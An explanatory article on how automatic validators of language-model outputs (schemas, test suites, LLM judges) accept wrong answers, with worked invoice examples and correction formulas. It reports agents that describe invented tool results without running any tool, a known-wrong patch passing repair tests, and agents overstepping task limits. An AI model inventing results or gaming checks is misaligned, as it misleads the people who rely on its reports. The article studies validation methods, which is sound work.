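# False positives in checking AI outputs: schemas, test suites and model graders

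## What a check decides and how its errors are counted

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, code and structured data, some of which is wrong. Someone chatting with a model can judge its replies, but when software calls a model thousands of times a day, nobody is there to read them. Developers therefore put an automatic check between the model and whatever uses its output, such as a payment system, a code repository or the training run of another model. A validator is any procedure that automatically accepts or rejects a model's output, whether it is ten lines of code or a second language model.

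A wrong output that a validator accepts is a false positive, and a correct output that it rejects is a false negative. False negatives waste time and money because the software has to ask again or call in a person. A false positive usually causes no extra work or expense at first because nobody notices it. A wrong figure, for example, goes into the accounts marked as correct.

### One invoice, three validators

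Suppose a company uses a model to read its suppliers' invoices and return the total due on each. One invoice lists three items at €410, €365 and €225, plus €80 of tax, for a total due of €1,080.

A schema check takes less compute to run than any other validator. A schema is a written description of the fields that data must have, their types and their permitted values. Extraction tools often take one as input. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), for example, describes a tool that returns invoice fields and line items in JSON, a standard text format for data, to fit a schema that the developer supplies. A schema check on the invoice total confirms that the field is there and holds a number. If the correct total is 1,080, the check accepts that number, but it also accepts 1,800 and 0.08.

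A test compares the output with an expected result. For the invoice, a short program can add up the line items and compare the sum with the total, which rules out 1,800. But the items come to €1,000, so this test also rejects the correct total of €1,080 and accepts €1,000, the figure before tax. Adding the tax to the equation fixes both errors. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) gives a fuller set of such rules, with equations for the document's arithmetic and a requirement that the tax rate lie between 0 and 1. The two sides of an equation may differ by up to 0.5% to allow for rounding, so a total that is €5 off would pass on this invoice. The check skips any equation with a missing field, so if the model overlooks the tax, the tax rule isn't applied. The line items also come from the same model as the total, so if the model skips the €225 item and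 adds up the rest, the numbers agree with each other and the wrong total passes.

A model-based grader, or LLM judge, is a second language model that receives the invoice and the proposed total and returns a verdict. Nobody has to foresee discounts and credit notes and write a rule for each. But the verdict is also a model output, with its own error rate, and it depends on what the grader gets to see. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) points out that a judge that reads only the answer cannot detect the clearest sign of invention, a total that appears nowhere on the invoice. The system in that paper instead searches the document for the value, looks for a label such as "Amount Due:" beside it, and then reconciles line items, tax and total.

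Checks differ in their procedure and in the property they test. A deterministic validator applies fixed rules and returns the same verdict every time, while a model-based one relies on a language model's judgement. Either kind can test form (is it a number?) or meaning (is it the right number?). The line-item test is deterministic and tests meaning, whereas the LLM judges compared in *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) decide whether responses comply with a required format. The distinction matters for predicting errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of validators in model training, found that whether a validator tends to accept too much or reject too much depends on what it tests and who built it, not on whether it is deterministic or model-based.

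### Counting the four outcomes

Suppose a validator checks 1,000 extracted totals, of which 600 are correct. It accepts 90% of the correct totals and 20% of the wrong ones. The 90% is its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the 20% is its false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The validator therefore passes 540 correct totals and 80 wrong ones to the accounts. The wrong share of accepted outputs is 80 out of 620, or 12.9%.

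Now give the same validator a worse batch, faded scans perhaps, in which the model got only 200 totals right.

| | 600 of 1,000 correct | 200 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted (true positives) | 540 | 180 |
| Correct but rejected (false negatives) | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong but accepted (false positives) | 80 | 160 |
| Wrong and rejected (true negatives) | 320 | 640 |
| All accepted | 620 | 340 |
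| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 12.9% | 47.1% |

Nearly half of what passes is now wrong, although the validator's TPR and FPR have not moved. There are simply more wrong totals to let through and fewer correct ones to dilute them. With *p* for the share of outputs that are correct before any check (the base rate), the general rule is:

wrong share = (1 − *p*) × FPR ÷ [*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR]

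The same effect occurs in medical screening, where a positive result is weaker evidence of disease when the disease is rare. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formula for the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. The base rate can outweigh improvements to the validator. Cutting the FPR on the faded scans from 20% to 5% would still leave 40 wrong totals among the 220 accepted, or 18%, which is a higher share than with the original validator on the good batch.

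### From the pass rate back to the truth

In practice nobody knows *p*. What a developer sees is the pass rate, *q*, the share of outputs that the validator accepts. Correct outputs contribute *p* × TPR to it and wrong outputs contribute (1 − *p*) × FPR:

*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* = FPR + *p* × (TPR − FPR), and therefore:

*p* = (*q* − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

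For the good batch this is (0.62 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.60, and for the faded scans it is (0.34 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 = 0.20. Both results match the actual share of correct outputs in the batch, but the formula can't identify which outputs are correct.

The raw pass rate of the good batch, 62%, was close to the true 60% only because 80 wrong acceptances offset 60 wrong rejections. On the faded scans, the raw rate is 14 points too high. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel when two thirds of outputs are correct. The pass rate is too high when fewer are correct and too low when more are. Ravikumar (2026) reports a real case of errors partly cancelling in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*. An LLM judge had to decide whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. Measured against 201 human labels, it made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so its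 overall rate was off by only 4 points even though it was wrong about 24 items.

Epidemiologists call the correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detects 94.1% of infections and correctly clears 96.9% of uninfected people, which gives a corrected estimate of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the 96.9% is based on only 32 uninfected people in a validation study.

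The denominator, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for one that accepts wrong outputs exactly as often as correct ones. Collot and colleagues read it as a slope: the true gap between the two invoice batches is 40 points, the gap in pass rates is 28, and 28 is 0.7 of 40. The correction stretches the compressed scale back to its full length, and it stretches any measurement error along with it. At J = 0.7, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes 1.4 points in the estimate. At J = 0.1 it becomes 10. At J = 0 the pass rate is the same whatever the truth, so there is nothing to recover. (J also governs how well a model can learn from an imperfect validator's rewards.)

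The variance formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the problem. Suppose the invoice company measures the TPR on 100 correct totals and the FPR on 100 wrong ones, all labelled by people, and then runs the validator on 1,000 more. For the good batch, the 95% interval around the estimate is about 8 points either way. With a validator whose TPR is 0.5 and FPR is 0.4, the interval grows to 77 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. Running that validator on a million invoices would still leave the interval too wide, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

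Since late 2025 several groups have applied the correction to LLM judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tried it on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, measured its error rates on a tenth of the human votes and corrected its verdicts on the rest. For all six models they studied, the corrected win rates were closer to the human ones than the raw rates were. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

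A judge saves human labour only if it requires fewer human labels than labelling a random sample of outputs directly. None of the judges that Lee and colleagues placed on Chatbot Arena beat direct sampling. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a judge with a model under test on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for models, and only 6 needed fewer human labels than direct sampling. None did on MMMU-Pro, an exam with images, where GPT-5.5 as a judge had a TPR of 0.844 but an FPR of 0.402, so J was only 0.442.

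This weakness doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly. Correcting Claude's verdicts would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

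*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a comparison of two models can go wrong when the judge's J is low. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a Mistral Large judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the correction, using one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded a lead for Gemma. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which no longer showed either model to be better. A different estimator, which relies on the human labels when the judge is weak, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead threefold.

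The formula's weak point is its assumption of a shared set of error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the base rate changes, provided the judge treats correct and wrong outputs as it did before. That condition often fails. If faded scans raise the invoice validator's FPR from 0.2 to 0.3, it passes 420 of the second batch, and the formula with the old rates gives 31% correct instead of 20%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar shift between models, with graders catching fewer of the errors that stronger models make. The bias can also run the other way. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) took error rates from a full set of items and applied the correction to easier subsets, where it overshot. More calibration data does not fix such a mismatch, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes about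 its own comparison. With 48 calibration items per group, its interval included zero, and a larger sample would have narrowed the interval without showing that the error rates carried over.

Small calibration sets also produce impossible answers, because the formula returns a negative share whenever the pass rate falls below the assumed FPR. Ravikumar had only three human-confirmed missing items for one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. A negative result is better read as a sign that the error rates do not fit the data.

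### Reading published error rates

The 80 wrong totals that pass in the good batch are 20% of the wrong outputs, 12.9% of the accepted outputs and 8% of all outputs. For the faded scans, the figures are 20%, 47% and 16%. Any of the three may be published as a "false positive rate", but only the share of wrong outputs is the FPR in the formulas above. Sometimes the unit differs as well. In one result that Gupta and Joshi collect, the tests for a set of short programming problems accept 15.3% of the samples that stricter tests reject. In another, an attacker who could try repeatedly got a known-wrong patch past the tests on 28.5% of the tasks in a software repair benchmark. The first figure is a share of samples and the second is a share of tasks with at least one successful attempt, so the higher figure does not show that the repair tests are weaker. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch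 Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 33 studies of such patches and declined to combine their rates for this reason.

A clear report gives the denominator of each error rate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) states that its judge accepts 10.4% of absent checklist elements and rejects 0.1% of present ones. It also reports how it handled verdicts that the software could not parse, a detail that is easy to overlook. The judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of the 180 responses with a usable verdict, and for 79.5% of all 210 responses if unusable verdicts count as errors.

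Papers on defect detection tend to call a flagged defect the positive. A missed defect is then a false negative, though the same error is a false positive when acceptance is the positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in the same form as above but uses it to estimate a failure rate, so its TPR is the share of failures that the judge catches. The judge in *ScopeBench* (2026), which looks for AI agents overstepping the limits of a task, flags too much, which is a false negative problem when acceptance is the positive. Swapping the labels leaves J unchanged, so the correction works under either convention as long as all of its terms follow the same one.

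*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) applies the defect convention to an automated agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automatic gate caught two. The paper reports this as a recall of 22%, which means the gate accepted 78% of the problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction cannot help in such a case, because a gate that never rejects anything gives a good agent and a bad one the same pass rate. The system's LLM judge had often recorded the problem, but the developers had set the gate to respond only to crashes and a few hard-coded conditions.

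All of these rates depend on a ground truth, the standard for whether an output is right, and somebody has to choose it. On the invoice, "total" might mean €1,000 or €1,080, so a validator that accepts €1,000 is right under only one reading. Zhou and colleagues count a solution to a maths problem as correct if its final answer matches the known one. Gupta and Joshi note that if the standard is valid reasoning instead, a right answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive. For program code, "correct" may mean that a patch passes the chosen tests, passes a wider set, behaves like the developer's own fix, or meets the project maintainers' standard for merging. A stricter standard turns some true positives into false positives, even if the validator stays the same.

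Human judgement, the usual last resort, also has an error rate. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, and in seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. A false positive that reviewers also overlook is not counted.

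## Data extracted into JSON: checking the schema

JSON data consists of named fields. A field's value can be text, a number, true or false, a list, or an object with fields of its own. JSON Schema is the usual standard for writing a schema for this data.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gives a schema for calendar bookings that shows most of what a validator does. A model receives a request for a meeting and must return the name of a calendar tool and six arguments: title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. The validator works from the outside in:

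1. It parses the text as JSON. A missing bracket, or a polite sentence before the first brace, ends the check here.
2. It confirms that the outermost value is an object with the two required fields, "tool" and "arguments". This schema forbids extra fields, so a third one would fail.
3. It compares the value of "tool" with the only permitted one. Other schemas have a list of permitted values, known as an enumeration.
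4. It moves into the nested "arguments" object and does the same there. All six fields must be present, the date must consist of four, two and two digits with hyphens between them, and the duration must be a whole number of at least 1.

If an output passes, the calendar software can read it and will find every field it needs. The date could still be 2026-99-99, because the pattern checks only the number of digits. More importantly, the validator receives only the output and the schema, so it can't check whether the output matches the request. In one of Ray's cases, the request was for a 30-minute meeting, the model returned a duration of 180, and the output passed.

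Validators also differ in strictness. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) used Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, in its default mode, which converts text such as "42" to a number and ignores extra fields. A stricter validator rejects outputs that contain either.

### Constrained decoding

When an output fails the schema check, many systems ask the model again. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* argues that this is slow, multiplies the cost and may never succeed. Constrained decoding instead prevents the model from producing output that violates the schema.

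A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Under constrained decoding, the software first works out which tokens could legally come next under the schema. It sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the rest. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this one:

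new probability of a permitted token = its old probability ÷ the total old probability of all permitted tokens

Suppose the output has reached the duration field, and the model gives 0.5 to a quotation mark (the start of "30 minutes" as text), 0.3 to the number 30 and 0.2 to the number 180. The schema requires a whole number, so the software masks the quotation mark, and the other two probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. A value of the wrong type is now impossible, but 180 is still permitted and is twice as likely as before. The quotation mark might have led to the right duration in the wrong type, but the mask can't move all of its probability to the number 30, because it only checks whether the next token is legal.

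The guarantee covers only the parts of the schema that the decoding software supports. The "JSON mode" that some providers offer guarantees only that the output parses. Verma notes that support for the full standard varies between implementations. JSON Schema also cannot express rules that compare one field with another, and an output that reaches its length limit halfway through an object is invalid. For these reasons, developers usually still run a validator after the decoder. But if the decoder works as intended, every output passes the schema whether it is right or wrong, so the validator's TPR and FPR are both 100% and its J is 0.

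### How many wrong outputs pass

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often data that fits its schema is wrong. They gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema. The test set has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on PDF documents and 115 based on recorded meetings. The meeting inputs were too long for one model. Every model worked from text, including transcripts of the documents and meetings, so weak image or speech recognition could not lower a score.

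Value accuracy is the share of individual values in the answer key that the model matches exactly at the same path, such as "directors, first entry, nationality". A response that fails the schema scores zero. The best value accuracy was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio, each from a different model. In one meeting about a new product, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". This is valid text in the right field, but the lower limit appears nowhere in the transcript.

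Exact matching is a harsh standard. A model loses the point if it writes "United States" where the key has "American", or if it leaves the prefix "ISBN:" off a correct book number. The answer key also has a weakness, because people wrote it with first drafts and checks from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that then came first on audio. The authors' company, JigsawStack, has its own model, Interfaze-Beta, in sixth place on the leaderboard.

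The results give a false positive rate for the schema check, meaning the share of wrong responses that pass, if a response counts as wrong when any part of it differs from the key. On the overall leaderboard, 99.3% of GPT-5.4's responses pass the schema and 46.9% are fully correct. Fully correct responses always pass, so 52.4% of all responses pass but are wrong. That is 98.7% of the 53.1% that are wrong. However, the leaderboard's pass rate includes audio and its fully correct rate does not. The false positive rate is 99.3% on text and images alone, and again 98.7% when both figures include audio, because almost no audio response is fully correct.

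| GPT-5.4 | Pass the schema | Fully correct | Wrong responses that pass (FPR) | Wrong share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 99.97% | 48.6% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Images | 92.0% | 10.1% | 91% | 89% |
| Audio | 86.9% | at most 0.9% | 87% | about 99% |

The schema catches a larger share of the wrong responses on audio than on text, but almost every audio response it accepts is wrong because, as with the faded invoices, the base rate of wrong responses is so high. A more lenient answer key would lower the last column but would hardly change the FPR on text, where only 0.03% of responses fail the schema. Even if only 5% of text responses were really wrong, more than 99% of those would pass.

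Singh and colleagues also turned on schema enforcement for three models on the audio records. Value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, so the results still need checking even when a provider enforces the schema.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested enforcement on a larger scale, with 22 models and 995 synthetic office emails such as sick notes and equipment requests. With the schema and an example in the prompt, the models produced 1,597 outputs that failed outright. When the software also enforced the schema, only 18 failed. Mistakes in the content, mostly wrong values, rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and the number of flawless outputs fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. Part of the rise in mistakes occurred because wrong values can be counted only in outputs that parse. That can't explain the result for GPT-4o,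 which the study included for reference. It had almost no outright failures without enforcement, yet its flawed outputs still rose from 473 to 555 with it.

The share of errors among valid outputs depends heavily on the task. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini on five business tasks and automatically scored each valid output. For extraction from invoices and complaints, 642 of 1,194 valid outputs scored below the 0.99 threshold, compared with 9 of 737 for report summaries. Shapiro and colleagues treat the low-scoring outputs as candidates for review because no person had confirmed the errors.

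### When the format changes the answer

The schema checks described so far missed errors that the model would have made anyway. Ray's study tests whether enforcing a schema also causes errors. It used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered the same 1,000 problems in five output formats, for a total of 15,000 outputs. The problems had known answers and covered two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, true-or-false logic, and tool calls. The main comparison is between asking for JSON in the prompt and enforcing a schema that allows only the answer.

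Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. About 31 points of that 39-point increase are wrong answers that used to be malformed and now pass the schema check. The other 9 points or so are additional wrong answers.

Logic was a partial exception. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct rose from 27.2% to 33.3%, because without enforcement the models had often put the right value in a malformed object. Accuracy on the answer alone fell from 36.8% to 33.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate overall with enforcement.

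An answer-only schema can lower accuracy because the model has to start its answer before writing any intermediate steps. A model that writes out the steps first can use them when it gets to the answer. If the answer is the only field, the first token after the field name commits the model to it. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy dropped from 32.2% to 5.3%. In a smaller trial with four models, Ray measured 26.8% accuracy with the answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that had a reasoning field, and 40.7% when the models reasoned freely first and put the answer into JSON afterwards.

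This explanation doesn't fit Ray's most striking result. On 200 calendar requests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced only valid outputs with and without enforcement, but enforcement cut the share with correct arguments from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the failures were wrong durations, even though the model only had to copy the duration from the request. Something else in the interaction between model and decoder must have caused the errors, and Ray found elsewhere that SmolLM2's accuracy changed with the decoding software.

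### The dispute over format and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the wider argument by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or similar formats, and that stricter formats generally lowered performance more. JSON mode often helped on classification tasks, where the model picks from a list. One cause of the worse reasoning was the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

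Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* in November 2024, writing for .txt, a company whose business is constrained decoding. His main objection was that the two conditions had different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use a tool without describing the tool or the schema, or even mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompts, reran three tasks with the same Llama model, and got slightly better results with constrained output: 78% against 77% on school maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects. His criticism of the prompts is sound, but the claim that constraints improve performance is weaker, because the four-point gain on last letters is a difference of six answers out of 150.

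Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick measured the effects of the format request and the decoder's mask separately by testing the same prompt with and without the mask. For six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and the mask by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models showed no loss from the request alone. Kurt was therefore largely right about the decoder, and Tam and colleagues were right that asking for a format can make answers worse.

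Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much accuracy a model loses by answering in JSON depends on how close it is to its limits. On hard competition maths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. *The Format Tax* had found no loss for the same Haiku model on a maths test. The schemas probably account for much of the difference between the two Haiku results. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. Running out of tokens doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit and no truncated outputs. A prose prompt that asked for the same content reduced both models' accuracy less, so the length of the instructions isn't the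 whole cause either.

The evidence of harm is limited for stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7's score on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven problems. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Both sides can accept the remedy of letting the model reason before the format applies. In Fan's tests, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does it in a single pass. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the decoder starts masking tokens that would break the format.

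### Whether a malformed output is a wrong one

In Ray's figures for prompt-only JSON, malformed outputs were wrong about as often as valid ones, so failing the schema check was not a useful warning sign of a wrong answer. Of all outputs, 61.5% were valid and 12.0% were both valid and correct, so 19.5% of valid outputs had the right answer, compared with 20.0% of malformed ones. The schema accepted 61% of correct outputs (TPR) and 62% of incorrect ones (FPR), which is no better than accepting 61% of outputs at random.

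The average hides opposite patterns in the logic and arithmetic problems. In logic, 82% of valid outputs were correct, compared with only 14% of malformed ones, so a format failure was good evidence of a wrong answer. In arithmetic, malformed outputs were correct more often than valid ones (43% against 10%), possibly because the models broke the format by writing out their working, which also helped them get the sum right. A developer who discarded malformed outputs would raise the accuracy of the remaining outputs in logic but lower it in arithmetic.

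Many format failures have little to do with whether the answer is right. Verma collected 681 outputs that failed because the model had wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences. With the fences removed, 48.0% passed. Most of the others also had a field that was too long. Neither fault makes a value false, but Verma didn't score whether the content was right, so the study can't show how many correct answers the check rejected.

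The software around the model can also affect how many outputs are valid. Shapiro and colleagues ran the same model on the same tasks through six Python set-ups, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 33% to 100%. Each item had three repeats, and in several cases the share was exactly one third. The plainest set-up reached 100% in a smaller follow-up. These results suggest that entire repeats failed for technical reasons.

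### Enumerations, ranges and cross-field rules

A schema can rule out more wrong values if its author knows something about the subject. An enumeration of nationalities that includes "American" but not "United States" would remove the mismatch in the benchmark. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode similarly helped with classification by narrowing the possible answers. But an enumeration accepts any value on the list, including a wrong one. If the right value is missing and there is no "other" or "unknown" option, constrained decoding forces the model to choose a false value.

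Ranges work the same way. The calendar schema sets a minimum duration of one minute and no maximum. A maximum of 120 minutes would have rejected the 180-minute booking, but it would also reject every genuine three-hour workshop and still accept 60 minutes in place of 30. Tighter rules cause more false negatives. For example, Verma's schema required identifiers to start with a letter, so it rejected "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for an entity whose name was that street address.

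Cross-field rules test whether the parts of an output agree. Verma's schema required the stated number of entities to match the length of the list, and a numerical confidence to fit its label. In one of the benchmark's records, the model lists two film directors with their nationalities and states whether the nationalities match. A rule could reject "true" for an American and an Italian. If the model wrongly listed both as American, "true" would pass, just as the invoice total passed when the model had also left out a line item.

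Such rules help only if they match the mistakes a model makes. None of the 1,126 failures in Verma's main analysis was classified primarily as a cross-field violation. When Shapiro and colleagues switched on task-specific validators, average quality rose from 0.966 to 0.973 for questions about company policy and from 0.920 to 0.933 for routing support requests, but stayed at 0.867 for database queries.

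## Tool calls and argument graphs: rule programs and language models on the same errors

The calendar booking in Ray's study is a tool call, a short structured message in which a model names a function and gives its arguments. Other software runs the function. An agent is a model that works through a task by making such calls and reading the results. Since a call is structured data, developers can enforce a schema on it, and many do.

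Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested schema enforcement on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but raised the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

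Assuming enforcement did not change Qwen's already valid calls, about 35% of the calls it made valid were correct, compared with 62% of those that were valid without it. Valid but wrong calls therefore rose from 32.5% to 42.5% of all calls, the same effect as in Ray's tests. Verma's test was fairly small, with 40 requests per category in each of five runs. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives examples from the same benchmark in which the function name and argument types fit the schema and only the values are wrong.

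A model should call nothing when none of the available tools suits the request. Qwen3-8B correctly did so in 91.5% of such cases and Mistral-7B in 46.0%. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) restricted three small Qwen3 models to a list of tool names plus "None", in English and Korean. The models then picked the right tool more often in all six combinations of model and language, but in four of them they correctly declined less often, by up to 29.5 points. In 545 of the 698 cases where the restriction corrected a failure to decline, the model had previously given no readable answer.

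### One wrong argument

To test whether a call is right, a validator needs something to compare it with. For this, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and a shop. Except for the calendar, whose contents change as agents use it, the tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out the correct result for a request. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged tool results through the simulator, and all matched.

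The validator reads the trace, a log of the agent's calls, the results and the final answer. It contains no language model and checks four things:

1. **Tools:** the agent ran every call that the request requires, in the right order where order matters.
2. **Parameters:** the arguments that the software actually executed match the request, allowing for differences such as date format.
3. **State:** if the task was to change something, such as a booking, the agent made the required changes and no others.
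4. **Answer:** the final answer contains every required value, and each value in it comes from the correct tool result, the request or a simple calculation.

Gurram's software planted an error by intercepting the agent's first call and replacing one argument before the tool ran. For example, it changed London to Manchester in a weather request, or moved a date by 180 days. The new argument always fitted the schema. The agent then carried on with the result of the altered call, and could recover only by noticing that something was wrong with the result and repeating the call.

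Gurram compared each run containing a planted error with a normal run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, 52.4% of the normal runs and 74.5% of the runs with a planted error failed validation. In 286 pairs, only the run with the planted error failed. In 47, only the normal run failed, which shows that results also vary between runs for reasons other than the planted error.

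In many runs there was no working call to corrupt. Among the 376 pairs in which the run with the planted error executed at least one call and none failed the schema check, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. In this group, the agents failed two thirds of the tasks they had solved without the planted error. Gurram treats this figure as descriptive because the group was selected by what happened after the error was planted.

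Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash) voted on the same answers. Gurram also applied a string-matching rule, which accepts an answer that contains either the start of a stored reference text or one of that text's first few longer words.

| Check | Error rate, normal runs | Error rate, planted error | Change, all pairs | Change where calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
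| Majority of three LLM judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| String matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The 2.5-point change measured by the judges could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 5.6. If the judges' error rates were the same in both conditions, detecting 2.5 points of a 22-point change would correspond to a Youden's J of about 0.11. But those rates must have differed for at least one model, DeepSeek-V3, which was 6.3 points more accurate with the planted error according to the judges and 32.6 points less accurate according to the validator.

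A schema check doesn't help detect planted arguments. Gurram tested a monitor that stops an agent at its second schema or tool error. It stopped 3.2% of the runs with a planted argument and 3.5% of normal runs on the same tasks.

The agents rarely recovered. In 157 of the 286 newly failed runs, they never made the call with the right argument. They may have had no warning. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of 1,191 agent runs with planted faults, points out that an agent may read affected data without getting any evidence of the fault. For instance, a tool can report success for a reservation change it never made.

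The size of the effect also depends on Gurram's set-up. The prompt did not include the argument names, so the agents often guessed them wrong. Showing GPT-4o-mini the argument schemas raised its accuracy on normal runs from 28.2% to 54.5%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger agents may detect a wrong result more often.

### What the judges had to go on

The judges had to compare each answer with a stored reference, but the references only described the task. Typical ones were "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and "Event deleted". None of the 356 references in the test sample contained a value that wasn't already in the request. With such a reference, a judge can't tell whether the tool returned a temperature of 31 degrees, or whether the agent called a tool at all. The judges marked about two thirds of answers wrong in both conditions, so the planted error could change few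 verdicts.

String matching was worse, scoring Gemini-2.0-Flash at 63.4% on 306 tasks, while the validator scored the same traces at 5.6%. In 94% of those traces, no tool had run. The model wrote the call and the final answer in a single response, and Gurram's software took the final answer and stopped before running the call. An answer could match by naming the right city even if the temperature it gave was invented.

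The same habit made Gemini-2.0-Flash look robust. Its error rate rose by only 0.6 points with planted errors because it hardly ever made a tool call that could be corrupted. Such behaviour was partly due to the software. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs in this set-up and in 93.5% with the interface designed for tool calls.

Human reviewers made similar mistakes. Three annotators labelled 100 traces using the same references, and all three agreed on 91. The validator could check 85 of the traces, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority label on 18. An adjudicator compared these 18 with the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none; the other two were ambiguous.

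In eight of the 18 cases, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four, the agent had rightly refused a request, such as one to book an occupied slot, but the annotators marked it wrong because the reference assumed a booking. If the validator's verdicts are the ground truth, the annotators accepted 13 of 61 wrong traces, a false positive rate of 21%. Their high agreement did not prevent these errors, because they all relied on the same uninformative references.

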